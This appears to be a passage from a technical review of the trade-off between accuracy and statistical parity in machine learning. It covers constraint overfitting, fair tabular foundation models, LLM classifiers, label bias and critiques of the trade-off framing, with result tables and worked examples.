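In *A Model Ensemble-Based Post-Processing Framework for Fairness-Aware Prediction*, Zhao and Ng (2026) leave a trained model unchanged and blend its scores with those of a very simple model. On Adult, the simple model uses only years of education. Most of their neural networks have one hidden layer of 20 units, but they also tried three-layer networks on Adult and COMPAS. With the deeper network on COMPAS, their method reached 65.0% accuracy, while FRAPPÉ, an older post-processing method, reached 60.2% with a larger gap between groups. The confidence intervals for accuracy overlap. These results show that blending still works on a deeper network, but they don't show whether depth changes how much accuracy is lost by enforcing parity.

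Their comparison of random forests with the 20-unit MLP is more useful. The table shows what both achieved with Reductions, a constrained training method.

| Dataset | Random forest | MLP |
|---|---|---|
| Adult | 84.0%, gap 1.2 | 83.9%, gap 1.9 |
| COMPAS | 64.4%, gap 0.3 | 66.1%, gap 4.1 |
| German Credit | 73.5%, gap 2.9 | 65.5%, gap 4.9 |
| Credit Card Default | 80.9%, gap 1.1 | 81.3%, gap 0.1 |

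Neither architecture is consistently more accurate near parity. The forest's large lead on German Credit comes from a test set of only 200 people. Calculating how much accuracy each model loses to the parity constraint would also require its unconstrained accuracy.

A developer can treat the architecture as another setting to tune. *Fairer and More Accurate Tabular Models Through NAS* does this with neural architecture search, in which an algorithm tries many network designs and keeps the best. The crude model above shows why unconstrained accuracy alone can be a poor guide to choosing a design. If group-specific thresholds are allowed, the developer can apply them to every candidate and compare validation accuracies at the target gap. Otherwise, the developer must train each candidate under the constraint. Either way, the final comparison needs separate test records.

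### Constraints that fail on new records

A flexible network can satisfy a parity constraint on its training data without satisfying it for new people. For example, it could memorise the records of 50 women with unusual feature values and accept all of them. This would narrow the gap between men's and women's acceptance rates in the training data, but it wouldn't change the acceptance rate among new applicants, who don't have those records.

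*Training Well-Generalizing Classifiers for Fairness Metrics and Other Data-Dependent Constraints* (Cotter, Gupta and colleagues, 2018) proposes fitting the weights on one set of records and adjusting the Lagrange multipliers on another. The second set influences the network only through the multipliers, so the network cannot easily memorise it. For two idealised versions of the method, the paper proves a bound on how much the constraint violation can differ between the second set and new records. The bound depends on the number of constraints and the size of the second set, but not on the size of the network.

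They tested a simpler version on simulated data, with the requirement that the true-positive rate be at least 97%. The models were a linear classifier and networks with 5, 10 and 100 hidden units. Using separate records brought the models closer to meeting the requirement on test data, with a slight loss of accuracy. It helped most with 100 units and least with the linear model. Overfitting isn't limited to huge networks, either. Cotter and colleagues chose 50-unit networks for Adult and COMPAS because networks of that size overfit there, and Rivas and Frank's MLP is slightly larger. (Rivas and Frank guard against this by saving only models that also meet the budget on validation records.)

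The evidence for larger networks comes mostly from images. *Technical Challenges for Training Fair Neural Networks* (2021) found that large image networks can overfit fairness constraints so badly that they become less fair on test data than networks trained without them. Optimizing fairness on held-out data didn't solve this problem. On a set of chest X-rays, a penalty that reduced the disparity between the sexes increased the disparity between age groups.

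The apparent contradiction with Cotter and colleagues may arise because the two methods use the held-out records differently. According to *Last-Layer Fairness Fine-tuning is Simple and Effective for Neural Networks* (2023), the earlier study fine-tuned the entire network on these records, so they became a second training set. The 2023 paper proposes fine-tuning only the last layer, which in a 64-unit MLP like Rivas and Frank's would leave 65 parameters free to fit the constraint instead of 6,657.

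In *Fairness via In-Processing in the Over-parameterized Regime*, Veldanda, Brugere and colleagues (2022) identified a failure that affects equal opportunity but not parity. They trained image classifiers of many sizes with MinDiff, a penalty that brings the groups' score distributions for truly positive records closer together. The penalty worked on small networks but had almost no effect on networks large enough to fit every training label. Such a network has a true-positive rate of 100% in both groups on the training data, so the penalty has nothing left to reduce, even if the rates differ widely on new images. Weight decay, early stopping and a method that keeps the training loss above a set level all helped.

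Veldanda and colleagues note that this mechanism doesn't apply to parity. On Adult, a network that reproduced every training label would accept about 31% of men and 11% of women, leaving a 20-point gap for a parity penalty to reduce. Large networks can still overfit a parity constraint by memorising individual records, but their failures under equal opportunity are weak evidence of how often this happens.

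### Tabular foundation models

Developers don't retrain a tabular foundation model for each table, so there is no training step in which to add a fairness penalty. *Training Fair Tabular Foundation Models* adds the fairness objective during pretraining instead. Its model, FairTFM, is a small six-layer transformer pretrained on 300,000 synthetic tables, each with 150 rows and six columns.

For every table, the pretraining algorithm picks a random column as the protected attribute, removes it from the ordinary inputs and, if it is numerical, divides its values into groups. The model receives some rows with their labels and groups, and predicts the labels of other rows whose groups are hidden. A second output predicts the hidden groups. A gradient reversal layer between this output and the transformer multiplies the gradient by −1, so the second output acts as an adversary to the transformer.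 After pretraining, a user only has to mark a column as protected in the labelled examples.

The tests cover 120 census tasks, which combine the five ACS tasks with three protected attributes (sex, age and race) and eight states. Another 12 come from six other datasets, including Adult, COMPAS and German Credit. The table shows average accuracy and the average parity gap in points. λ is the weight on the adversary's loss, and each value requires its own pretrained model.

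| Model | 120 census tasks | 12 other tasks |
|---|---|---|
| TabICLv2 | 77.1%, gap 12.0 | 79.6%, gap 10.1 |
| TabPFNv2.5 | 77.0%, gap 12.1 | 79.3%, gap 9.7 |
| Random forest | 74.5%, gap 11.3 | 78.6%, gap 10.2 |
| XGBoost (boosted trees) | 74.4%, gap 11.6 | 78.0%, gap 10.0 |
| Logistic regression | 72.8%, gap 10.7 | 78.4%, gap 9.9 |
| FairTFM, λ = 0.1 | – | 75.3%, gap 5.2 |
| FairTFM, λ = 0.7 | 72.9%, gap 7.7 | 75.2%, gap 4.9 |
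| FairTFM, λ = 1 | 72.6%, gap 7.5 | – |
| FairTFM, λ = 10 | 71.1%, gap 6.3 | 73.4%, gap 2.1 |
| FairTFM, λ = 25 | 68.8%, gap 5.9 | 70.8%, gap 1.1 |
| FairPFN | 69.0%, gap 4.3 | 73.7%, gap 4.5 |

On the census tasks, the two most accurate foundation models, TabICLv2 and TabPFNv2.5, also had the largest gaps, but these were only about half a point larger than those of boosted trees. On the other 12 tasks, the random forest had the largest gap, so larger gaps are not a general property of foundation models.

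On the census tasks at λ = 0.7, FairTFM had a gap 4.4 points smaller than TabPFNv2.5's and accuracy 4.1 points lower. At λ = 25, the gap was 6.2 points smaller and accuracy 8.2 points lower. These accuracy losses don't isolate the cost of parity, because FairTFM's transformer is deliberately lightweight. The proper baseline is nanoTabPFN, which has the same design and pretraining but no fairness objective. On ten tasks, FairTFM with λ = 0.7 had very similar accuracy to nanoTabPFN and a smaller gap. Much of the 4.1-point loss therefore probably comes from the weaker transformer.

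FairTFM compares less favorably with the trivial baseline from the section on measurement. Across the five ACS tasks, a constant predictor is right about 64% of the time nationally. If a developer used TabPFNv2.5 but gave a random half of people the constant prediction, the gap would be about 6 points and accuracy about 70%. FairTFM with λ = 25 has a similar gap and 68.8% accuracy. At λ = 0.7, it is about half a point more accurate than random replacement. This calculation is rough because the eight states may differ from the national average, but FairTFM doesn't yet offer a good trade-off to someone who can use a stronger foundation model. However, it preserves the ranking of individuals much better than random replacement, with an AUC of 0.754 at λ = 0.7.

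FairPFN, an earlier foundation model, is pretrained for counterfactual fairness, which means that a person's prediction would stay the same if their group were different in a causal model. This pretraining also narrows the parity gap. FairPFN's gap on the census tasks is 4.3 points, the smallest in the table, but it also has the lowest AUC there (0.695) and no setting for choosing another trade-off. On the other 12 tasks, FairTFM with λ = 10 has nearly the same accuracy as FairPFN and less than half the gap. *Training Fair Tabular Foundation Models* also describes FairTFM as more accurate than FairPFN on the census tasks, with a smaller gap, but that claim relies on models saved earlier in pretraining, which a developer would need validation data to find.

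The same paper compares FairTFM with XGBoost trained by exponentiated gradient on the 12 other tasks. At its smallest gap, 6.2 points, the constrained XGBoost was 77.7% accurate, 0.3 points below ordinary XGBoost. FairTFM reached smaller gaps but was at least 2.4 points less accurate. However, the constrained XGBoost's gap was about the same whether the permitted violation was 0.01 or 0.9, although a limit of 0.9 should have almost no effect. The experiment may therefore not show what exponentiated gradient can do.

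FairTFM also tests directly whether a model infers people's protected group. On ACSIncome records from Alabama, a separate classifier could predict the protected attribute from nanoTabPFN's internal representation with an AUC of 0.746, even though nanoTabPFN never received that attribute for those people. With FairTFM at λ = 25, the AUC was 0.542, close to guessing.

Few other studies have examined fairness in foundation models. *Towards Fair In-Context Learning with Tabular Foundation Models* (2025) applied the same fairness interventions to several of them and found that TabPFN generally gave better trade-offs than TabICL. *Causal Pre-training Under the Fairness Lens* (2026) notes that TabPFN's fairness has not yet been evaluated in detail, especially when the data change after training.

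### Language models as tabular classifiers

A general language model can also classify a table if a developer turns each row into text. Cherepanova, Lee and colleagues (2024) tested this for settings with almost no labelled data in *Improving LLM Group Fairness on Tabular Data via In-Context Learning*. They tried rewriting the instructions, tuning the prompt numerically, choosing the examples in the prompt, and asking the model to revise a batch of its own predictions. They report the ratio of the groups' acceptance rates, so 1 means parity. The table shows some results on Adult.

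| Model and intervention | Accuracy before and after | Parity ratio before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, rewritten instructions | 77%, 77% | 0.78, 0.94 |
| Mistral 7B, chosen examples | 83%, 80% | 0.36, 0.93 |
| Mixtral 8x7B, rewritten instructions | 79%, 78% | 0.51, 0.95 |
| Llama 3 70B, self-revision | 78%, 71% | 0.53, 0.89 |
| Claude Sonnet, self-revision | 79%, 73% | 0.50, 0.98 |

Rewriting the instructions seems to reduce accuracy very little, but the reported parity ratios are likely too good because Cherepanova and colleagues tried up to 100 versions and chose among them partly by their parity on the test records. Self-revision lowered accuracy on Adult to below the 75% that a constant predictor achieves, and on ACSPublicCoverage it worsened the ratio for both models.

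The method that chooses examples works much like group-specific thresholds, because it shows the model examples of the same sex as the applicant and uses a different share of positive examples for women and men. A decision-maker who can't legally use separate thresholds would likely face similar objections to this method. All these models date from 2024 or earlier, so their accuracies are weak evidence about current language models.

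### Missing comparisons

No study described here trains several architectures on the same tables, tunes them equally well, and measures the accuracy lost to parity at the same gaps with enough seeds to detect a one-point difference. Cruz and Hardt come closest in scale, but they tested equalized odds. A good experiment would include logistic regression, small and large MLPs, boosted trees and a foundation model. For each, it would report the accuracy of the unconstrained scores with group-specific thresholds and the accuracy after constrained training. If an architecture does well with thresholds but not with constrained training, its scores are good and the training method causes the loss.

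The effect of capacity needs a similar test on tabular data. Researchers could train MLPs of increasing width under a fixed limit on the parity gap and compare the gaps on training and test records at each width. Training each network with and without the protected attribute as an input would show how much of a large network's advantage comes from inferring the group. For foundation models, the most useful missing comparison is between TabPFNv2.5 with group-specific thresholds and FairTFM at the same parity gap.

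## Judging whether the trade-off is necessary

Some researchers describe the trade-off between accuracy and fairness as unavoidable, and others call it an illusion. They often disagree less than it seems, because the dispute combines four separate claims:

- Even the best possible classifier loses accuracy on the recorded labels when it has to satisfy parity.
- The loss is large enough to matter.
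- A model already in use can't become both more accurate and closer to parity.
- Accuracy on the recorded labels is the right measure of utility.

A lender could accept the first claim and reject the rest without contradiction. Each claim also needs its own kind of evidence, from a calculation of the frontier to an investigation of where the labels came from.

### The best possible classifier

For most tables, a statistical parity constraint lowers the highest attainable accuracy on the recorded labels. A constraint only removes options, so it can't raise that maximum, and it leaves it unchanged only if one of the most accurate classifiers already satisfies the constraint, as when equal shares of both groups have scores above 1/2. Experiments can't refute this, because a network that becomes more accurate under a constraint wasn't the best possible classifier to begin with.

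The same table can have a trade-off between fairness and accuracy under one fairness criterion and none under another. *Is There a Trade-Off Between Fairness and Accuracy?* (Dutta, Wei and colleagues, 2019) traces the accuracy loss under equal opportunity to separability, which is how well the columns distinguish a group's positive records from its negative ones. Suppose half of each group is positive and everyone takes one test. Within each group, the scores of positive people and of negative people are each normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. Their averages are 3 apart in group A but only 2 apart in group B. The most accurate cutoff for each group is halfway between its two averages. With these cutoffs, 6.7% of the positive people in group A and 15.9% of those in group B are refused.

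Statistical parity does not reduce accuracy here, because the original cutoffs already accept half of each group. Enforcing equal opportunity by lowering group B's cutoff until 6.7% of its positive members are rejected, as in the other group, would raise group B's error rate from 15.9% to 18.8% and create a parity gap of 12 percentage points.

### Whether the loss is large enough to matter

Whether the trade-off is necessary depends on the dataset. On benchmarks, the parity gap tends to grow with accuracy, as *Cauchy-Schwarz Fairness Regularizer* (2025) also reports, but published accuracy losses range from a fraction of a percentage point to more than ten. A loss is easier to judge when converted into errors. In the earlier example with two groups and uniform scores, a loss of 0.35 percentage points means about 350 more errors per 100,000 people, which could be trivial for a mailing list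 but serious for a medical test.

*Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy* (Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani, 2020) provides field evidence that the accuracy loss can be negligible. It covers four settings in which a program can help only a limited number of people or places. Three were projects with government agencies, and the fourth used public data from DonorsChoose, a crowdfunding site for teachers.

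| Setting | Whom the model selects | Groups | p-value for the change in precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental health outreach, Kansas | 500 people at risk of being jailed | White and non-white | 0.84 |
| Housing inspections, San Jose | Buildings likely to have serious violations | Higher- and lower-income areas | 0.47 |
| School dropout, El Salvador | 10,000 students at risk of leaving | Over-age for their grade or not | 0.71 |
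| Classroom crowdfunding | 1,000 projects at risk of going unfunded | Poorer and less poor schools | 0.83 |

Rodolfa and colleagues trained random forests, boosted models, decision trees and logistic regressions on past records. They chose group-specific thresholds using records from a later period and tested them on records from the period after that. The thresholds equalised recall (the true-positive rate) across groups while keeping the number of people selected fixed. Before the adjustment, recall was 50% higher for white people in the Kansas project, and the disparity in El Salvador reached 250%. The adjustment reduced these disparities substantially and changed precision by less than 1 percentage point in every setting. The p-values alone wouldn't prove that no precision was lost, but the measured changes were also small.

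The criterion here is equal opportunity, not statistical parity. When base rates differ, equal true-positive rates can leave a large parity gap, as in the lender's example, so reaching parity could require further changes to the list.

In *Embracing Contradiction*, Dai and Xiao (2025) cite the project results as evidence that criteria based on error rates often reduce accuracy only slightly. They contrast these criteria with parity, which they say tends to reduce accuracy. It is reasonable not to apply the finding directly to parity. But the losses in the project results are probably small because most of the changed decisions are close calls, and that reason applies to parity too. For example, moving 50 of 500 places from people with an average score of 0.45 to people with an average score of 0.40 loses 2.5 correct selections, which lowers precision by half a percentage point.

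The apparent size of a loss also depends on the metric. If a program selects 500 people from 10,000 who are eligible, a one-point drop in precision means that five more places go to the wrong people. Each misdirected place causes one false positive and one false negative, so accuracy over the whole population falls by only 0.1 points. The program's staff can notice a loss that looks negligible when reported as accuracy.

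### Models already in use

Any model below the frontier can gain on both measures, and few models in use are likely to be exactly on it. Auerbach, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Testing the Fairness-Accuracy Improvability of Algorithms*, developed a statistical test for such gains:

1. Split the records at random and train a candidate model on one part.
2. On the other part, test whether the candidate is more accurate for each group and has a smaller disparity. It has to pass on all of these measures.
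3. Repeat with new splits and take the median p-value. At the 5% significance level, the median must be below 2.5%.

Using several splits makes it harder for an analyst to try one split after another and report only the most favorable.

Auerbach and colleagues applied the test to a commercial algorithm that a hospital used to enroll patients in an intensive care-management program. The data covered 48,784 patients, of whom 5,582 were Black, and the algorithm enrolled the 3% with the highest risk scores. They measured accuracy for each group by how many chronic illnesses its enrolled patients had in the following year, and disparity by the difference in accuracy between the groups. Their candidate algorithm was a random forest.

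| Average over seven splits | Hospital's algorithm | Candidate |
|---|---|---|
| Illnesses per enrolled Black patient | 6.5 | 7.6 |
| Illnesses per enrolled white patient | 5.1 | 7.4 |
| Disparity | 1.4 | 0.25 |

The median p-value was 0.0001. The test also supported the stronger conclusion that a model could cut the disparity by 64% without losing accuracy for either group. When Auerbach and colleagues measured accuracy by health costs instead, they could no longer establish an improvement. The hospital's algorithm predicted costs while the candidate models predicted illness, so much of the gain probably came from changing the label. So whether a model can be improved depends partly on what its owner wants it to predict.

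A developer can run the same test with the parity gap in place of this disparity. A positive result shows that the current model can be improved. A negative result is ambiguous, because there may be too few records or the search may have missed a better model. The test is relevant to American disparate impact cases, where a court or agency may ask whether a less discriminatory alternative would serve the same purpose.

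In *Tradeoffs are Domain Dependent*, Smith, Harvey and colleagues (2026) found joint gains in accuracy and fairness on a much larger scale, in American property taxes. County assessors estimate what each home is worth, and the tax is supposed to be proportional to that value. But assessors tend to overvalue cheap homes and undervalue expensive ones, so owners of cheap homes pay too large a share. Smith and colleagues call this regressivity and use it as their main measure of unfairness. Their data cover 26 million sales from 2018 to 2023 in 2,844 of the country's 3,007 counties.

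One experiment compared two linear models trained for each of 2,059 counties. The first model used three characteristics of each property, such as its size and year of construction, and the second used up to twelve more. Accuracy and fairness both changed significantly in 908 counties, and both improved in 907 of them. The other experiment started from the assessments that counties actually used and added neighborhood data from the Census Bureau. Accuracy and fairness both changed significantly in 238 of 1,619 counties. Both improved in 229 of them, and one improved while the other worsened in the remaining nine.

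Greater accuracy doesn't guarantee fairer taxes. Owners usually appeal to lower an assessment that is too high. In Cook County, Illinois, owners of the most expensive fifth of homes appealed four times as often as owners of the cheapest fifth. Successful appeals can therefore make assessments more accurate overall while making the tax more regressive. Smith and colleagues also caution that trade-offs may be more common where assessors already work near the frontier.

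The property-tax result doesn't carry over to parity, because a perfect assessment of every home would have no regressivity, but a perfect classifier violates parity whenever base rates differ. Liu, Simchowitz and Hardt (2019) prove in *The Implicit Fairness Criterion of Unconstrained Learning* that in many settings a learned score violates parity more as it approaches the best possible score. Adding new columns alone could therefore improve accuracy and widen the parity gap.

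Adding new columns and a parity constraint together can still improve both accuracy and parity. In the two-group example, the best classifier under exact parity is 72.8% accurate. A lender whose current model is 68% accurate with a parity gap of 8 points could switch to it and improve on both measures. The new classifier would still be 0.35 points less accurate than the best unconstrained model, so a lender can improve on both measures even when parity unavoidably reduces accuracy.

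### How a constraint can raise test accuracy

Constrained networks are sometimes more accurate on test data than their unconstrained versions, as some models trained with fairness methods were in Cruz and Hardt's study. The simplest explanation is that the unconstrained network was poorly tuned.

A parity constraint can also act as regularisation, limiting how much of the chance variation in the training data a model fits. Suppose 55% of people in every group are positive, no column helps predict which ones, and one small group has only 30 training records. There is about a 23% chance that fewer than half of those records are positive. An unconstrained group-aware network may then learn to reject the whole group, which is correct for 45% of its new members. A parity constraint would push the network to treat the small group like the larger ones and accept everyone, raising accuracy in the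 small group to 55%.

Dai and Xiao argue more generally that conflicting objectives prevent a network from fitting any one of them too closely. In one of their examples, a network learned to label objects and estimate depth in the same images, and it improved on both tasks when its training algorithm managed the conflict between them. This example supports the mechanism but isn't evidence about parity. A developer can check whether a constrained network's advantage depends on parity by giving the unconstrained network ordinary regularisation, such as weight decay, and tuning it equally well. If the advantage disappears, the developer didn't need parity to get it.

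Label noise is a third explanation. If the training labels understate one group's qualifications and the test labels don't, a parity constraint may correct some of the error. If the test labels have the same fault, measured accuracy can fall even when the predictions improve.

### A worked example with biased labels

A label may record a biased decision or an incomplete measurement. In COMPAS, someone who commits a crime and isn't caught counts as not having reoffended. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) describes experiments that relabelled some of a disadvantaged group's positive records as negative. The relabelling strongly affected the group's true-positive rate and had a much larger effect on fairness than underrepresentation did.

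Suppose groups A and B each have 100 people, and 50 in each group are truly qualified. Ten qualified people in group B went to a college that past assessors undervalued, and the records wrongly list them as unqualified. The dataset has a column for college, and its other columns perfectly predict whether everyone else is qualified. The records therefore show 50 qualified people in group A and 40 in group B.

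| Classifier | Accepts in A | Accepts in B | Accuracy on the records | Accuracy on the truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | 50 | 40 | 100% | 95% |
| Parity, also accepting the ten from the college | 50 | 50 | 95% | 100% |
| Parity, refusing ten qualified people in A | 40 | 40 | 95% | 90% |

The unconstrained network learns the assessors' bias and scores 100% on the records. Both parity classifiers score 5 points lower, but one corrects every mistake in the records and the other adds ten new mistakes. A third way to reach parity is to accept ten more people, chosen at random from the 60 in group B whom the records list as unqualified. This also scores 95% on the records, but its accuracy on the truth averages 91.7%, which is worse than having no constraint.

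Parity can therefore lead to correct decisions but doesn't guarantee them. The developer can't use accuracy on the records to identify the better classifier, because all three versions score the same, and has to find out whether the people whose decisions change are really qualified.

The effect of a parity constraint depends on the pattern of the labelling errors as well as their number. If the assessors had instead mislabelled a fifth of group B's qualified people at random, every qualified person in that group would have a score of 0.8, and the unconstrained classifier would accept them all and satisfy parity. If they had mislabelled three fifths at random, the score would be 0.4, and the unconstrained classifier would refuse everyone in group B. A parity constraint would then fix the problem completely, because the most accurate way to satisfy it would be to accept the 50 qualified people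 in group B. Accepting a person with a score of 0.4 adds 0.2 expected errors on the records, whereas refusing a qualified person in group A adds one.

### When a constraint provably recovers the truth

Blum and Stangl (2019), in *Recovering from Biased Data*, study this kind of recovery in general. They assume that the best classifier accepts the same share of each group and has the same error rate, η, in both, with errors spread evenly. Biased data collection then removes some of group B's records, mislabels some of its remaining positive records at random, or both. With unlimited data, the classifier that is most accurate on the biased data, subject to equal opportunity, is often also the best classifier on the unbiased data. For example, if group B is at most a quarter of the population and η is below one third, this holds however many records are missing or mislabelled, provided some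 correctly labelled positives remain.

Missing records can make a perfect classifier violate parity. In Blum and Stangl's example, half of each group is positive, but half of group B's positive records never enter the table, so positives make up only a third of group B's records. A perfect classifier on this table would accept half of group A and a third of group B, and a parity constraint rules out these unequal rates.

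Blum and Stangl also call parity inadequate against mislabelling, but that seems too strong. If every record is present and only the labels are wrong, the right classifier still accepts equal shares of both groups. With r for group B's share of the population, parity recovers it when

(1 − r)(1 − 2η) + r[(1 − η)(1 − 2ν) − η] > 0,

the same condition that Blum and Stangl give for equal opportunity under mislabelling. The case with three fifths mislabelled satisfies it, since r = 0.5, η = 0 and ν = 0.6 give 0.4. *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?* (2023) extends their analysis and gives necessary and sufficient conditions for recovery under parity. The college example is outside the model because the mislabelling there depends on a column.

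### Three studies that assume or simulate the truth

Wick, Panda and Tristan (2019), in *Unlocking Fairness*, point out that researchers acknowledge that labels are biased when they design fair models, but then measure accuracy against the same labels. Real datasets seldom include unbiased labels, so Wick et al. created some. In one set of experiments, they used fully simulated data in which the true label was independent of the group. In the other, they treated the recorded COMPAS labels as the truth, selected test records so that both groups had equal base rates, and then added bias to the labels.

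The proposed method penalises the squared soft gap on unlabelled records. The experiments, each repeated ten times, compared it with the same penalty on the training records, a method that reweights the training records, and ordinary classifiers. On the biased labels, the fairer classifiers sometimes had lower F1 scores, which combine precision and recall. On the unbiased labels, they did better than the ordinary classifiers, and their advantage grew with the amount of bias.

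Wick and colleagues also tested the constraint on COMPAS without equalising the base rates. It lowered performance on the unbiased labels when label bias was low and raised it only when label bias was high. So whether the constraint helped depended on whether parity was closer to the truth than the recorded labels were.

In a further experiment, they held label bias at 20% and removed positive examples of the protected group from the training data. The penalty on training records and the reweighting method both overcorrected in that group's favor. The penalty on unlabelled records stayed close to parity because those records still represented the population. This suggests that measuring the parity gap on a representative sample, even one without labels, could remedy the problem of Blum and Stangl's missing records. *How to be fair?* (2024) re-examines these experiments and reaches a more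 favorable conclusion about reweighting, that it corrects selection bias but not label bias.

The main objection is that the experiments build in the conclusion. One NeurIPS reviewer of *Unlocking Fairness* (2019) calls the assumption that the unlabelled data are fair a critical limitation and criticises the reliance on synthetic data. The meta-reviewer recommends accepting the paper for its ideas despite weak experiments. Wick and colleagues accept that their conclusions don't apply where their assumptions fail. Their simulations show how a measured loss in accuracy can hide a real gain, but not how often this happens.

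Dutta and colleagues assume that the labels are correct but the columns describe the disadvantaged group less clearly, as a test might if some people had never had a chance to prepare. They prove that any classifier that satisfies equal opportunity but isn't the most accurate one on the given data is both fair and optimal on some "ideal" distributions, though the trade-off on the given data remains.

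This result shows only that an ideal distribution exists, which is a weak requirement. In the college example, even the parity classifier that refuses ten qualified people in group A would be perfect in a world where everyone it refused was unqualified. Dutta and colleagues offer a way to search for ideal distributions, but a developer still needs outside evidence that the distribution found resembles the real population.

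Leininger, Rittel and Bothmann (2025), in *Overcoming Fairness Trade-offs via Pre-processing*, try to construct the fair data by estimating what each person's columns and label would be if the protected attribute had no effect on them. They start from a causal graph, a diagram of which variables affect which, and then adjust the data, for example by replacing a value at the 70th percentile of one group with the value at the 70th percentile of the other. They test two such methods on 25 simulated credit datasets for which they also know the true fair data.

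They trained boosted trees on the original data with increasingly strong penalties on the soft gap. As the gap narrowed, AUC fell on the original test records but rose on the true fair records and on both reconstructed versions. Models trained and tested on the reconstructed data had about the same AUC as those on the original data, but their parity gaps averaged 1.8 points instead of 17.5.

The real data were 83,808 mortgage applications from Wisconsin in 2022. Lenders approved 67.9% of the white applicants and 48.6% of the Black applicants. Reconstructing the data reduced the models' parity gap from 19.1 points to about 1, while AUC fell from 0.716 to 0.712 or 0.713. But the reconstruction also changed the test labels, so the AUCs before and after it measure how well the models predicted different outcomes. The original labels also recorded the lender's decision, not whether the borrower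 repaid. The experiment shows that the method removed the group difference, but it doesn't show that the new labels are closer to what applicants deserved.

Leininger and colleagues say that the method needs a correct causal graph and that they treated every effect of race on the outcome as unjust. Someone who considers debt a legitimate reason for refusal, even when race has affected that debt, would want different labels. The method makes such assumptions explicit but can't establish whether they are right.

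### Checking the labels

A developer can often estimate how much label bias matters without relabelling the whole table. In the two-group example with uniform scores and a population of 100,000, the exact-parity classifier accepts about 3,470 people in group B whom the unconstrained classifier rejects. About 1,830 of them have negative recorded labels. If one of those labels is wrong, the parity classifier has one fewer error than it appeared to have and the unconstrained classifier has one more, so the gap between them shrinks by two. The parity classifier's 350-error disadvantage therefore disappears if about 175 of the 1,830 labels, or just under 10%, are wrong and all other labels are right.

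The developer can have reviewers investigate a random sample of the cases in which the two classifiers disagree. The reviewers shouldn't see the recorded label or either prediction, and they need better evidence than the original assessors had, or they may repeat the same mistakes. The sample should include both groups, because some people refused only under parity may also have wrong labels. If the outcome can be observed only for accepted applicants, as with loan repayment, the lender may have to approve a few applicants it would normally refuse.

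If parity lowers accuracy on the recorded labels by only a fraction of a point, a modest amount of mislabelling could reverse the result, but the mislabelling would have to be widespread to reverse a large loss.

### Criticism and defense of the trade-off framing

Cooper and Abrams (2021), in *Emergent Unfairness in Algorithmic Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Off Research*, object to treating fairness and accuracy as a trade-off. They argue that plotting one against the other assumes from the start that they conflict. Researchers then write about the "cost of fairness" but rarely the "cost of accuracy", so only fairness has to be justified. If the labels contain past discrimination, accuracy partly measures agreement with it. Cooper and Abrams conclude that the trade-off is then between fairness and unfairness, which they call tautological.

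They also criticise what the curve leaves out. Equal rates aren't always fair, since correcting an old injustice may require unequal treatment for a time. A decision can also have later effects, as when detaining someone before trial makes a future arrest more likely. Collecting more data about the disadvantaged group, the usual advice for improving both measures, can increase surveillance of people the authorities already watch more closely. This surveillance concern applies to Dutta and colleagues' recommendation to collect more features under some conditions, but applies less to Smith and colleagues' use of published neighborhood averages.

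The best defense of the frontier is that it describes the consequences of each choice without determining which to make. Its slope shows how much accuracy is lost by closing another point of the parity gap, or how much extra gap must be accepted to gain another point of accuracy. Without the frontier, a developer might accept a method that loses 5 points of accuracy when another could reach the same gap by losing only one. Dai and Xiao add that conflicting measures often represent different people's values, so dropping one hides somebody's concern.

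The charge of tautology is also too broad, because most biased labels still contain useful information. When a label is mostly sound, predicting it less accurately harms someone. For example, a lender who ignored default records because some were unfair would approve more people who couldn't repay, including some from the group that parity is supposed to help.

Cooper and Abrams are right that measuring a parity constraint's accuracy loss on recorded labels is not enough when those labels are in doubt. They recommend that researchers state their assumptions about fairness and check whether their conclusions hold when those assumptions change. For a parity constraint, that means reporting the accuracy loss on the recorded labels alongside an estimate based on investigated cases.
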